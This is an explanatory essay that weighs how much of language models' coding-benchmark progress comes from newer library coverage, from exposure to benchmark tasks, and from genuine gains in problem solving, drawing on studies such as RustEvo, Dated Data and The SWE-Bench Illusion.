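# How much of language models' progress at coding comes from newer training data about newer software libraries

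## Library versions, knowledge cutoffs and coding benchmarks

Large language models can write software because their training data includes public code. Each new model usually scores higher on programming tests than the last one, and it has usually also trained on newer text. That newer text may explain part of the improvement. Most programs use libraries, which are packages of ready-made code that change from year to year, and newer training data contains more about the versions that programmers now use. The newer model may also have trained on the test questions or something close to them, or it may simply have become better at solving problems.

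A library's interface, or API, is the set of functions it offers, each with a name and a list of parameters. A program that gets a name or parameter wrong will crash or compute the wrong thing, even if its logic is sound. Maintainers release libraries in numbered versions, and a new version can add, rename or remove functions. In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) tracked the public functions of three popular Python libraries (PyTorch for machine learning, and NumPy and SciPy for numerical computing) across 29 versions. They count a function as evolving if any version studied adds, removes or alters it, and as stable otherwise. Between 33% and 71% of the functions were evolving, depending on the library.

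### How a model learns a library

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model reads text and adjusts its internal weights to predict what comes next. It learns about a library from pages that mention it, including official documentation, programs in public repositories, and questions and answers on forums. In *VersiCode*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) built test items from all three kinds of source and found that most models completed snippets from the forum Stack Overflow much better than snippets from application code. They suspect this is because application code is more varied and Stack Overflow makes up a large share of the training data.

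A single web page can contain very little information about a library's versions. In the PyTorch forum thread *Torch.lstsq didn't work*, a user reports that Python cannot find a function named `lstsq`, and the reply explains that version 1.2.0 introduced the function. The thread provides one example linking a function to an error and a version number. A lot of code online has no version number, so a model sees calls from many versions mixed together with nothing to tell them apart.

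This is why a function with few examples fares badly. Suppose the training text contains many nearly identical places where a programmer needs a certain calculation, and function $i$ appears in $n_i$ of them. The model's prediction error is smallest when it gives function $i$ the probability

$$p_i = \frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j}$$

If 900 of 1,000 such places use an old function and 100 use its replacement, the best prediction gives the old function a probability of 0.9. A model that always writes the most likely continuation will never write the new one. Real models also respond to the surrounding code, and later training shifts these probabilities, so the formula is only a first approximation. A handful of examples also gives a model little evidence about parameter order and default values. Cipollone and colleagues found a similar pattern in practice, where models that missed the right function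 tended to fall back on common ones that exist in most versions.

Outdated API calls stay in public code for years. In *How and Why LLMs Use Deprecated APIs in Code Completion?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) searched public repositories for 145 pairs of outdated calls and their replacements from eight Python libraries. They collected 9,022 pieces of code with an outdated call and 19,103 with a replacement. For PyTorch the counts were 4,726 and 6,406, and for the language-model library Transformers, outdated calls outnumbered replacements, 100 to 63. They cite an earlier finding by McDonnell and colleagues that programmers eventually upgrade only 22% of outdated uses. Wang and colleagues also found that models trained on such code reproduce the old calls.

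### A function that changed its name twice

Wang and colleagues open with the example of a PyTorch function that has had three names. The function solves least-squares problems: it finds the $X$ that brings $AX$ as close as possible to $B$, where $A$ and $B$ are tables of numbers. Fitting a straight line to scattered points is a familiar case.

The first was `torch.gels`. In version 1.2, in August 2019, the maintainers renamed it `torch.lstsq`. The code change, PyTorch's *Rename gels to lstsq (#23460)*, kept the old name as an alias with a deprecation warning, which tells users that the name is due for removal. The maintainers removed the alias in version 1.3, and PyTorch's *pypi torch 1.3.0*, a copy of that version's release notes, lists the removal among the breaking changes. In version 1.9, in June 2021, they deprecated `torch.lstsq` too, in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq`. The old function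 still ran but gave a warning, as PyTorch's *Deprecate torch.lstsq (#57743)* explains, until PyTorch removed it in version 1.13, in October 2022.

| Installed PyTorch | `torch.gels` | `torch.lstsq` | `torch.linalg.lstsq` |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1.1 | runs | fails | fails |
| 1.2 (August 2019) | runs, with a warning | runs | fails |
| 1.3 to 1.8 | fails | runs | fails |
| 1.9 to 1.12 (from June 2021) | fails | runs, with a warning | runs |
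| 1.13 and later (from October 2022) | fails | fails | runs |

The first change only renamed a function. The second was more error-prone, because the new function takes its two arguments in the opposite order and returns its results in a different form. PyTorch's documentation page *torch.lstsq* gives `torch.linalg.lstsq(A, B).solution` as the replacement for `torch.lstsq(B, A).solution[:A.size(1)]`. In that page's example, $A$ has 5 rows and 3 columns and $B$ has 5 rows and 2 columns. If a program passes these to the new function in the old order, the shapes still fit, so Python raises no error, and the function returns a 2-by-3 table when the right answer is 3-by-2. A model that learned the new name from a few recent pages and the argument order from years of older code would write this bug. An agent (a model that works in a loop with tools, so that it can run its code and correct it) would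 quickly notice a missing function, but here it would get no error message to react to.

Three models could understand least squares equally well and still write different code because their training data ends in December of 2018, 2020 and 2022. The predictions here are guesses from those dates, not test results. The 2018 model can only have seen `torch.gels`, so it will write that, and its code will fail on every version from 1.3 on. The 2020 model has seen years of `torch.gels` and sixteen months of `torch.lstsq`, so it could write either. If it writes `torch.lstsq`, its code will run on versions 1.2 to 1.12. The 2022 model has seen all three names, but examples of `torch.lstsq` have accumulated for more than three years and examples of its successor for only eighteen months. This model may well write `torch.lstsq`, which fails on the newest PyTorch version available in December 2022.

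Version 1.2 also removed ten other linear algebra functions, according to its release notes, PyTorch's *New TorchScript API*. Newer data can also make a model worse at writing code for older versions. In *LibEvolutionEval*, Kuhar, Ahmad and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that has to solve a system of linear equations in PyTorch and writes a call that is right for version 2.2 but wrong for version 1.2. They warn that old models cannot predict the latest functions and that new ones may forget deprecated functions, which is a problem for anyone maintaining an older program.

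### What a knowledge cutoff leaves out

Developers usually publish a knowledge cutoff for each model, the date after which they say its training data contains little or nothing. For at least three reasons, a model may not have learned every library version released before its cutoff.

The first is that people write most of the code for a release after the release. Cipollone and colleagues parsed about 70,000 public files that list the library versions a project needs, and found heavy use of versions several years old. A model whose data ends a month after PyTorch 1.13 came out may have seen the release notes but hardly any programs written for it, while a model whose data ends two years later has seen far more. In tests by Wu and colleagues, accuracy on items from library source code fell steadily as the release year moved from 2015 towards 2023, which is consistent with this explanation.

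Web crawls are also full of old pages. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, measured how much this matters by estimating a model's "effective cutoff" separately for each source. They collected monthly copies of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured each model's perplexity on every copy. Perplexity is a score for how badly a model predicts a text, so the month with the lowest perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

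For three models trained on a dataset known as the Pile, the method gave the expected result: perplexity dipped sharply at March 2020, the date of the Pile's Wikipedia copy. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from 2023, yet the model fitted the Wikipedia of mid-2019 best. When Cheng and colleagues searched the training data, they found that over 80% of its Wikipedia documents were older than 2023. They attribute this to the many old pages in recent crawls and to deduplication software that misses near copies. The Pile provides good evidence that duplicates have this effect. Its builders deliberately included their Wikipedia copy three times, and a version of one of these models trained without the repeats lost the sharp dip and had an earlier effective cutoff.

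That evidence comes from encyclopaedia articles and fairly small models with open data, so it may not carry over to code. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, studied something closer to code. They trained models on web crawls from May 2013 to July 2024, one month at a time, and tested how well the models predicted the documentation of successive PyTorch and NumPy releases. In some runs they mixed in an equal share of every earlier month. On documentation from about the same time as the model's latest data, the old material made PyTorch predictions worse (the error score rose from roughly zero to 0.119) and NumPy predictions better (it fell from 0.070 to 0.038). A score of zero matches a model trained on all the months together. They attribute the difference to the libraries' ages, since NumPy is older and features most in early crawls, while much of the early material predates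 PyTorch. So the same mix of old and new data, with the same final date, can improve predictions for one library and worsen them for another. They also found that models' knowledge of a given month's Wikipedia often peaked after training on crawls from years later, perhaps because the crawls pick up Wikipedia's changes late.

The last problem is that developers continue training a model after pretraining, using worked examples and programming exercises with automatic checks, and this material can be newer than the pretraining data. Whether the published cutoff covers these later stages depends on the developer. A stated cutoff is therefore a weak indicator of what a model has seen of a particular library. Cipollone and colleagues found that models do worse on newer library versions and that closeness to the stated cutoff does not explain the difference.

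### How a benchmark turns code into a score

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with automatic tests. The model reads a task description and writes code, a script runs the code against the tests, and the task counts as solved if every test passes. The score is the share of tasks solved. Because a model can give different answers on different tries, researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds. If a model makes $n$ tries at a task and $c$ of them pass, the estimate is

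$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over all tasks. With ten tries and three passes, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@3 is about 0.71.

How much libraries matter depends on the benchmark. The early and widely used HumanEval has 164 problems that resemble simple interview questions, so knowledge of newer libraries can't help a model much there. Other benchmarks are full of library calls, and scores on them depend on which versions are installed on the test machine. Benchmark builders therefore pin each library to an exact version, such as `torch==1.8.0`, so that every model faces the same conditions. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) shows this dependence with a benchmark named VersionExec. It runs tasks from BigCodeBench, a set of library-heavy problems, in paired environments with older and newer library versions, and the same answer can pass in one and fail in the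 other.

A model could lose points on a benchmark pinned to an old library version because it uses newer functions. For example, code that calls `torch.linalg.lstsq` fails on a benchmark pinned to PyTorch 1.8. Newer training data helps on such a benchmark only if it contains more about the pinned version. It often will, since people keep writing code for a release for years.

The larger difficulty is that models usually differ in several ways at once. A newer model typically has more recent data, more data in total, a different size and a different training method, and commercial developers seldom publish enough to separate the effects of these differences. Some studies have made controlled comparisons. Li and colleagues trained their own models, so they could vary the data while keeping the model's size fixed, and Cipollone and colleagues compared three sizes of one model, Qwen3.5. But nobody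 outside the commercial developers can run such controlled comparisons on their flagship models.

### Library coverage, test exposure and problem-solving gain

Library coverage is the amount of documentation and example code for a given library version in a model's training data. Suppose a benchmark task pinned to PyTorch 1.13 requires a least-squares fit. An older model writes `torch.gels` and fails, while a newer one writes `torch.linalg.lstsq` and passes. Both models identified the right operation, but only the newer one's training data included the current function name. The coverage explanation is the view that much of the gain between models, whether on benchmarks or in everyday use, comes from differences like this in training data.

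Test exposure is any contact in training with a benchmark's items, near copies of them or its type of task. Contamination is the narrower case in which the training data included the items themselves or equivalents of them. For example, if someone posts the least-squares task and a working answer in a public repository, and the newer model trains on that page, it may pass by reproducing the answer. The same problem about rainfall instead of house prices, with every variable renamed, is a semantic duplicate, which a search for matching text will miss.

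Problem-solving gain is the improvement that remains when library coverage and test exposure are equal. For example, a new task might give readings from several faulty sensors and require the most plausible true values, without mentioning least squares. An older and a newer model both get the PyTorch documentation, and neither has seen anything like the task. The older model would average the readings, while the newer one would treat the task as a least-squares problem and give the unreliable sensors less weight.

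The same source can add to both coverage and exposure. For example, a repository that contains a benchmark's solutions also contains ordinary examples of library calls. Problem-solving gain is the improvement left after subtracting the effects of coverage and exposure, so any coverage or exposure that a study fails to measure will look like better problem solving.

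## The case that newer library coverage explains much of the gain

The coverage explanation depends on how common cases like the renamed least-squares function are. In its strongest form, the argument has five premises:

1. A large share of programming tasks, on benchmarks and in everyday work, depend on library functions that maintainers added or changed recently.
2. A model usually gets such a function wrong if its training data contains little or nothing about it, even if the model reasons well.
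3. Each new model has seen more documentation and example code for the library versions that people currently use.
4. That extra material is enough for a model to get the functions right, with no improvement in its reasoning.
5. Benchmark scores and users' impressions credit a task solved this way just as they credit one solved by better reasoning.

The first four premises are empirical, and any of them could be false for a particular pair of models or a particular benchmark. For benchmarks, the fifth premise follows from the scoring method, since a test script only checks whether the code passes. If all five hold, coverage explains some of the gain, but whether it explains much of the gain has to be calculated.

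### A simple accounting model

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, of which 30 require interfaces newer than the old model's training data. The old model solves 60% of the other 70 tasks and 20% of the 30, so it scores 42 + 6 = 48. A new model reasons equally well but was trained on data that covers the newer interfaces. It solves 60% of all the tasks and scores 60, so coverage accounts for the whole 12-point gain.

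Now suppose that the models and their success rates stay the same, but only 5 of the 100 tasks depend on newer interfaces. The old model scores 57 + 1 = 58 and the new one scores 60, so the smaller share of affected tasks alone reduces the gain to 2 points.

In general, let $a$ be the share of affected tasks, $r$ the old model's success rate on the other tasks, and $c$ its success rate on the affected ones. If the new model differs only in coverage, then

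$$\text{gain} = a\,(r - c)$$

The gain from newer library coverage is largest when the old model fails every affected task ($c = 0$). It then equals the share of tasks affected ($a$) times the success rate on other tasks ($r$). If 5 of 100 tasks are affected and the success rate on the others is 60%, coverage can add at most 3 points.

Real models probably differ in both coverage and reasoning, which makes it harder to divide the gain between them. Suppose the new model in the first example solves 72% of all 100 tasks, so the score rises from 48 to 72. Suppose also that solving an affected task requires both finding a solution and getting the interface right, and that the old model gets the interface right a third of the time (a third of 60% is 20%). Giving the old model the newer coverage first adds 12 points, leaving 12 for better reasoning. Giving it the better reasoning first adds only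 9.6 points, because it still gets most of the new interfaces wrong, leaving 14.4 for coverage. Coverage therefore accounts for 50% or 60% of the gain, depending on the order, and neither figure is the single right answer even when every number is known.

The share of affected tasks also depends on which two models we compare. A library change can matter only if one model's training data covers it and the other's doesn't, so the share should be larger for models three years apart than for models three months apart. And programmers mostly call functions that don't change. In the real code that Cipollone and colleagues sampled, stable functions outnumbered evolving ones by about five to one.

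### Why users might notice coverage more than benchmarks do

How much a new model helps a user depends on the tasks that come up in their work. Someone building on a framework that changes every month might find that half their tasks involve recent interfaces. At the success rates in the example above, that person would see a gain of 20 points from newer library coverage alone. A colleague who maintains old numerical code might see no gain from the same model.

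Long programs also magnify small differences in coverage. Cipollone and colleagues point out that even an agent writes hundreds of library calls per file in a single pass. Suppose a file has 50 calls and errors are independent. A model that gets each call right 98% of the time will produce an error-free file 36% of the time. At 99.5% per call, this rises to 78%. An agent that runs its code will fix many of the calls that crash, so the difference in finished work would be smaller, but the user would still see fewer failed attempts with the more accurate model.

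A function that no longer exists is also easy to recognise, and a model may suggest the same one every time, so users notice when the suggestions stop. Better reasoning about an unusual problem is harder to spot because users rarely know what the old model would have written. They therefore probably overestimate how much library coverage matters in their work overall.

In *DSPy*, a thread on Google's AI developer forum, a user describes learning Python libraries with Gemini models. Outdated knowledge had caused few problems until the user tried DSPy, a library for writing programs that call language models. The Gemini 2.0 models' knowledge seemed to cover DSPy only up to version 2.3.7, but the current 2.6.x versions connected to Gemini quite differently. The March 2025 experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro still suggested the outdated call `dspy.Google`. After the user showed it a good deal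 of evidence, the model switched to the current `dspy.LM` and wrote instructions for using it in future sessions.

This partly fits the coverage explanation, since information was enough to fix the problem. But the newer model made the mistake too, so a new release didn't by itself bring coverage up to date. A blog post from June 2026, *The Library Version Your Coding Agent Remembers Wrong*, describes a similar failure, in which an agent still calls a function eight months after maintainers split it in two. Reports like these illustrate the problem but can't show how common it is, since few people write about calls that worked.

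### When newer data lowers a score

The same accounting shows how much a model could lose on a benchmark pinned to old library versions. Suppose 10 of its 100 tasks need functions that maintainers have since replaced. An old model solves 60% of both those 10 tasks and the other 90, so it scores 60. A new model reasons equally well but uses the newer function in half of those 10 tasks, and that code fails on the pinned version. It solves 60% of the other 90 tasks but only 30% of the 10, so it scores 57. Someone reading the scores would conclude that the new model was slightly worse at programming.

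*GitChameleon 2.0* (2025), a benchmark of tasks for specific library versions, includes a task that requires computing a Bessel function, a standard function in physics and engineering. The right call is `torch.special.i0` if the task's PyTorch version includes that module, and `scipy.special.i0` if the version is older. A model with more recent training data has probably seen more examples of the PyTorch call, and would be more likely to use it in versions where it doesn't exist.

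If newer library coverage explains much of the gain, scores should rise substantially on tasks that use current library versions, change little on tasks without libraries, and sometimes fall on tasks pinned to versions that people have stopped writing about. Such losses would hide part of any real improvement in problem solving. On a benchmark that mixes old and new versions, the gains and losses from coverage could cancel out, even if coverage changed the result on many individual tasks.

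### How often models write outdated calls

The best-known evidence that models get changed library functions wrong comes from *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected 28,125 functions from public code, cut each one off just before the line with the library call, and asked seven models to write the next line. The models ranged from CodeGen, with 350 million parameters, to the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5. Among completions that used either the outdated call or its replacement, 25% to 38% used the outdated one, depending on the model.

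That range covers only the completions that used either function, though people often quote it as if it covered all of them. Only 9% to 23% of completions used either one, so outdated calls made up roughly 3% to 8% of the total. Wang and colleagues didn't try to judge the completions that used neither function, many of which may have been reasonable ways to do the same thing.

The models chose the outdated call 70% to 90% of the time when the surrounding code came from a function that originally used it, and 9% to 18% of the time when the code came from a function that used the replacement. The overall figure therefore depends on the mix of old and new code in the test. For someone writing new code with a current library, the lower range is the better guide. The difference also implies that the models had often learned both functions and picked whichever fitted the context. More coverage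 of the new function would help, but so would a better ability to tell which library version a program is written for.

One comparison in the study supports the coverage explanation particularly well. Wang and colleagues tested three sizes of CodeGen with the same design and training data. As the model grew from 350 million to 6 billion parameters, the share of completions that used either the outdated function or its replacement rose from 11% to 23%. The larger model was much better at choosing the operation the code needed. But the share of those completions with the outdated call also rose, from 25% to 34%, so greater ability without newer data didn't make the code more current.

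The outdated share was about 50% to 70% for PyTorch but around 20% or lower for NumPy, scikit-learn and TensorFlow. Wang and colleagues attribute much of this difference to how similar the code around the old and new functions looks. When PyTorch moved its linear algebra functions to a new module, the surrounding code often stayed the same, so a model had few clues about which name to use.

These figures come from models that are now several generations old, but *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) and *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) still cite them as evidence of the problem. The figures are good evidence that training data can lead a model to write outdated calls, though they are poor evidence of how often current models do so.

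### Rust functions from before and after the cutoff

A more direct test compares the same models on functions from before and after their knowledge cutoffs. *RustEvo^2* (Liang, Gong and colleagues, 2025) does this for Rust, which has a new release about every six weeks. (The June 2026 blog post mistakenly gives the paper's results as figures for Python libraries.) The test covers 588 API changes, 380 from Rust's standard libraries and 208 from 15 other packages. A language model wrote a programming task and tests for each change. The task descriptions don't name the function, so a model being tested has to know that it exists or find another solution.

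The comparison used 204 tasks based on releases from July to October 2023 and 220 based on releases from September 2024 to January 2025. The five models tested had knowledge cutoffs between October 2023 and July 2024. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved on its first try, without and with a description of the relevant function.

| Model | Cutoff | 2023 tasks | 2024–25 tasks | 2023 tasks, function described | 2024–25 tasks, function described |
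|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | October 2023 | 61.8 | 30.5 | 73.0 | 41.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | 53.9 | 29.1 | 67.2 | 36.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | March 2024 | 52.9 | 32.7 | 69.1 | 42.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | June 2024 | 54.4 | 35.9 | 73.5 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | July 2024 | 57.4 | 34.1 | 71.6 | 46.4 |
| Average | | 56.1 | 32.5 | 70.9 | 41.4 |

Without descriptions, the average fell from 56.1% to 32.5%. We would expect a large drop like this if newer library coverage explained the gain. But the two columns come from different tasks, and no model in the comparison had a training cutoff late enough to cover the 2024–25 releases. Harder later tasks alone would produce much the same results.

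There are some signs that they were harder. Describing the function should help most where a model has never seen it, so the gap should shrink. In fact it grew, from 23.6 to 29.5 points. Liang and colleagues suggest that models make better use of a description when they already have some experience with the function, which is plausible. But harder tasks would also produce this pattern. And o1-mini's data ended in October 2023, so it can have seen very little code written after the releases behind the earlier tasks. It still did better on those tasks than any other model. (Some of the functions had existed in unstable form before their official release, which may have helped.)

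The type of change could also affect scores. On the full benchmark, with descriptions supplied, models solved an average of 65.8% of tasks about newly stabilised functions, compared with only 38.0% of tasks about functions whose behaviour changed while their name and parameters stayed the same. If the later releases had more changes of the second type, scores would fall even if the cutoff had no effect.

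Liang and colleagues also compared 50 evolving functions with 50 that had stayed the same since before 2023. Ten models, again given the descriptions, averaged 54.6% on the evolving functions and 72.2% on the stable ones. Since the gap remained even when the models had the facts about the interface, a lack of those facts can't fully explain it.

The tests may also make coverage look more important than an ordinary benchmark would, because they check that the answer uses the intended function. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to return the first few elements of a sequence and used an older, less safe method when a newer function was available. The older method still works, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge, so most benchmarks would accept it.

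The paper also tests retrieval, in which a program searches the documentation and adds the relevant parts to the prompt. For functions released after the cutoff, this raised the average score of five models from 34.9% to 48.4%. The models' weights stayed the same, so the gain must come from the added information. This is good evidence that information about a library can raise a model's score with no change in its reasoning. The paper also reports an average of 57.7% when models are given the exact description, but that matches the same models' average on all 588 tasks, so it can't be compared with the other two figures.

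Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *NovelAPIBench*, found that information had a larger effect in Python. They looked for functions that 21 libraries had added or changed after December 2023. They kept only the tasks that a given model failed three times in a row without help and that a stronger model could solve with full documentation. This left 1,670 tasks for one 7-billion-parameter model. The model solved 67.2% of them when a few usage examples were added to the prompt, but only 3.2% when given just a description in words of what the function does.

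That selection makes the result look like stronger evidence about progress than it is, because the remaining tasks were ones where missing information was likely to be the problem. The result does show that a fairly small model can fail many tasks purely for lack of information. The value of examples also fits the idea that new models benefit from the code people write after a release, as well as the official documentation. Liu and colleagues conclude that a fixed benchmark about new functions becomes less informative as later models train on more recent code.

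### Whether newer models know newer libraries

The argument also depends on newer models having better coverage of current libraries, and release dates are a poor guide to this. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) compares Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, with Gemini 3 Flash, released in December 2025. Both have a stated knowledge cutoff of January 2025, but Anthropic also says Claude's training data ends in July 2025, so Claude may have seen more recent material even though it was released first. If Gemini 3 Flash did better on a new library, newer coverage would probably not be the reason.

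A later training cutoff doesn't guarantee that a model will use current library versions. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,000 programming tasks from Stack Overflow and asked them to state the version of each library they used. The models mostly chose from a small set of popular releases, which were 9 to 31 months older than the models' cutoffs. This evidence is indirect, because a model might name an old version and still write code for a newer one. But it suggests that models' knowledge of libraries lags well behind their cutoffs, as one would expect if most example code appears long after a release.

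The coverage explanation is compatible with a lag between a model's library knowledge and its training cutoff. If every model's library knowledge is 18 months behind its cutoff, a model with a cutoff one year later still has library knowledge that is one year newer. With such a lag, gains should come mainly from library versions that were well established by the newer model's cutoff, and a version released shortly before it should make little difference.

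### Training the same model on older and newer data

Researchers who train their own models can vary the age of the data directly. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained four models of 1.5 billion parameters on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, respectively. They then trained each model further on examples of five tasks, drawn from news, Twitter and science, and tested it on material from different years.

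Scores fell as the gap between the pretraining data and the test material grew. The average loss was about 0.4 points per year, and news tasks lost the most, at 0.6 to 0.7. Further training on examples from the same period as the test material didn't remove the effect. In a much smaller model, with 20 million parameters, the average loss was under 0.1 points per year. If larger models are more sensitive to the age of their data, today's models could be more affected, but two model sizes are weak evidence for a trend.

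Models did worse on test material from both before and after their data was collected, although the loss was steeper for newer material. Longpre and colleagues warn that a recent test can therefore put older models at a disadvantage, and that an old test can understate what newer models can do. A benchmark pinned to old library versions could understate newer models' abilities in the same way.

None of their tasks involved code, and the effect could be quite different there. The language of news articles changes gradually, whereas a library can remove a function in a single release and break every program that calls it. A loss of 0.4 points per year is therefore weak evidence of how much a coding benchmark score would change. Later collections of web text were also more varied and of lower measured quality, so they differed from earlier ones in more than age.

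The month-by-month training runs by Li and colleagues come closer to the question because they tested how well models predict library documentation. In the runs with no older data mixed in, the error score for PyTorch rose from roughly zero on documentation from the time of the model's latest data to 0.175 on documentation from later releases. A score of 0.175 means that perplexity was about 19% higher than for the model trained on all the months together.

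NumPy showed no such pattern. The score was 0.070 for documentation from about the same time as the training data and 0.065 for later releases. NumPy's documentation probably changed less, so older data was about as useful as data from around the time of a release. Together, the two libraries support a narrow version of the coverage explanation, in which newer data helps a lot with libraries that change quickly and hardly at all with others.

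In the same runs, Li and colleagues also found that newer data could make predictions worse. The model's predictions of NumPy documentation improved as the training data advanced to 2016, then got worse until 2024. They attribute the decline to the model forgetting what it had learned from the early crawls. Commercial developers usually train on old and new data together, so their models may forget less.

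These runs are limited evidence about programming. The versions of the model with later data had also trained on more text in total, so data age wasn't the only difference. But more training should have helped with both libraries, so it is unlikely to explain a pattern that appeared only in PyTorch. A more serious limitation is that predicting documentation is a different task from writing a program that runs. Li and colleagues relied mostly on prediction error because, at this scale, they had trouble finding tests of correct answers that gave a clear signal. A 19% higher perplexity might correspond to many failed programs or to very few.

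### The missing share

To estimate coverage's share of progress, we'd need to know how many tasks depend on newer library functions. Suppose, generously, that coverage caused the whole 23.6-point gap in the Rust comparison. It would then add about 3.5 points on a benchmark where 15% of tasks required functions that only the newer model had seen, and about 12 points if 50% did. Whether either figure is "much of the gain" depends on how much the total score rose, which differs for every pair of models.

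None of these studies counted how many tasks are affected in the benchmarks developers usually report, or in a sample of programmers' daily work. Nor did any of them retrain a recent flagship model on older library data while keeping everything else the same. There is strong evidence that coverage can change whether a model's code works, especially for libraries that change quickly, but coverage could still explain either a small or a large share of the progress between recent models.

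## The case that exposure to the tests explains much of the gain

A rival explanation is that newer training data raises scores because it includes the benchmark's own tasks, reworded versions of them, and practice at the same type of task. Exposure to a test helps only on that test or others of its kind, whereas knowing a library helps on any new program that uses it. For example, a newer model that has learned `torch.linalg.lstsq` from the documentation can fit lines to house prices, rainfall or sensor readings, but one that has only memorised the answer to a benchmark task about house prices may be no better than the old model at the other two.

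Suppose an old and a new model reason equally well, and each can solve 60% of a benchmark's 100 tasks unaided. The new model saw 30 of the tasks in training and solves 90% of those, so it scores 42 + 27 = 69. In general, if $e$ is the share of tasks that only the new model has seen, $q$ its success rate on them, and $r$ the success rate without exposure, then

$$\text{gain} = e\,(q - r)$$

If the old model had also seen the same 30 tasks, both models would score 69 and exposure would explain none of the gain. Exposure can therefore explain the gain only if newer models have had more of it than older ones. That is plausible, because people copy and discuss a benchmark for years after its release, but finding exposure in one model doesn't show that newer models have had more.

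### Codeforces problems before and after a cutoff

Some of the early evidence came from programming puzzles. In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo on problems from two websites. Codeforces hosts programming contests, and Project Euler sets mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing code. The models' training data mostly ended in September 2021, and both sites had published problems for years before and after that date.

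As in the Rust comparison, the later problems might have been harder. Roberts and colleagues therefore counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public code on GitHub. If the models had learned answers from that code, they should do better on widely copied problems, but only on problems from before the cutoff. The researchers estimated this effect with a regression that controlled for the difficulty rating each site gave its problems.

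The Codeforces results fit the prediction. For problems from before the cutoff, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the GitHub count was associated with 4.5% higher odds that GPT-4's program would pass a test. This is a small difference, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 51%. For problems from after the cutoff, there was no association. For the older Project Euler problems, the same rise was associated with 47.8% higher odds, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 60%. Neither model solved any of the later Project Euler problems, so no association could have appeared there.

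Library coverage is a poor explanation for the Codeforces pattern, because contest problems need little beyond a language's built-in functions. It is harder to rule out that the newer problems are more difficult. Roberts and colleagues noticed that the median length of inputs in the public tests rose from 18 characters before the cutoff to 38 after it, and they accept that some unmeasured factor could have affected both exposure and performance. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Limited Reasoning Ability on Coding Problems*, Jo, Engelmann and Choi (2025) also found that models did worse on more recent problems, regardless of the difficulty human experts had assigned, but those ratings may miss what makes a problem hard for a model.

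### Remembered fixes in SWE-bench

Much of the later argument concerns SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark of real software repairs. In each task, a model receives an issue (a bug report or request posted on GitHub) and the project's code from before the fix. The model must change the code to pass hidden tests from the original fix. In 2024, OpenAI worked with software engineers to select 500 clearer tasks, known as SWE-bench Verified, and model developers began reporting scores on it with most major releases. All the tasks come from 12 public Python projects, so a model trained on recent code from those projects may have seen the answers even if its developer filtered out the benchmark itself.

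Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, looked for signs of such memories with two tests. In the first, ten models saw only the project's name and the issue, and had to name the file that needed changing. In the second, the researchers deleted the functions that the original fix had changed, and asked models to write them again from the issue and the rest of the file. They then measured how many five-token sequences in a model's version matched the original exactly. (A token is a word or piece of a word.)

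| Source of tasks | Correct file named | Highest overlap with the original function |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60–76% | 35.0% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 57–71% | 28.9% |
| Newer issues from SWE-bench projects | 50–68% | 18.3% |
| Issues from pandas and PyTorch | up to 53% | 17.7% |

A model can often guess which file an issue is about because it knows the project. For example, a complaint about ridge regression in scikit-learn probably concerns `sklearn/linear_model/ridge.py`. This knowledge would help with any task in scikit-learn, so it is closer to library coverage than to test exposure. The drop between Verified and newer issues from the same projects is better evidence that models remember particular tasks. But the newer issues came from only three of the 12 projects, and engineers had not screened them for clarity. The pandas and PyTorch issues were the earliest available,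 so some may involve file layouts those projects no longer use.

The overlap results are harder to attribute to general knowledge of a project, which doesn't supply the exact wording of a function. But neither test measures how many tasks a model solved because of memorization.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know why models still failed the remaining tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that the description omitted.

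The company's other reason was that models had been trained on the answers. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

Flawed tests make memory more valuable, as one of OpenAI's examples shows. In a task from Django, a framework for building websites, the hidden tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. A good programmer could fix the problem and still fail the tests. GPT-5.2 passed, and its written reasoning included the detail that the parameter had appeared in about version 4.1. According to OpenAI, the model had information about the release notes.

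Release notes are ordinary library documentation, but they can also reveal the answers to SWE-bench tasks. Those tasks ask for changes to the libraries themselves, and release notes describe what changed in the next version. Training on them therefore adds to both library coverage and test exposure.

OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflect exposure to the tests. Its examples are strong evidence that exposure happened, but it didn't publish the number of tasks each model remembered or a comparison with older models. Without those figures, nobody can tell how much of the six-point rise came from exposure.

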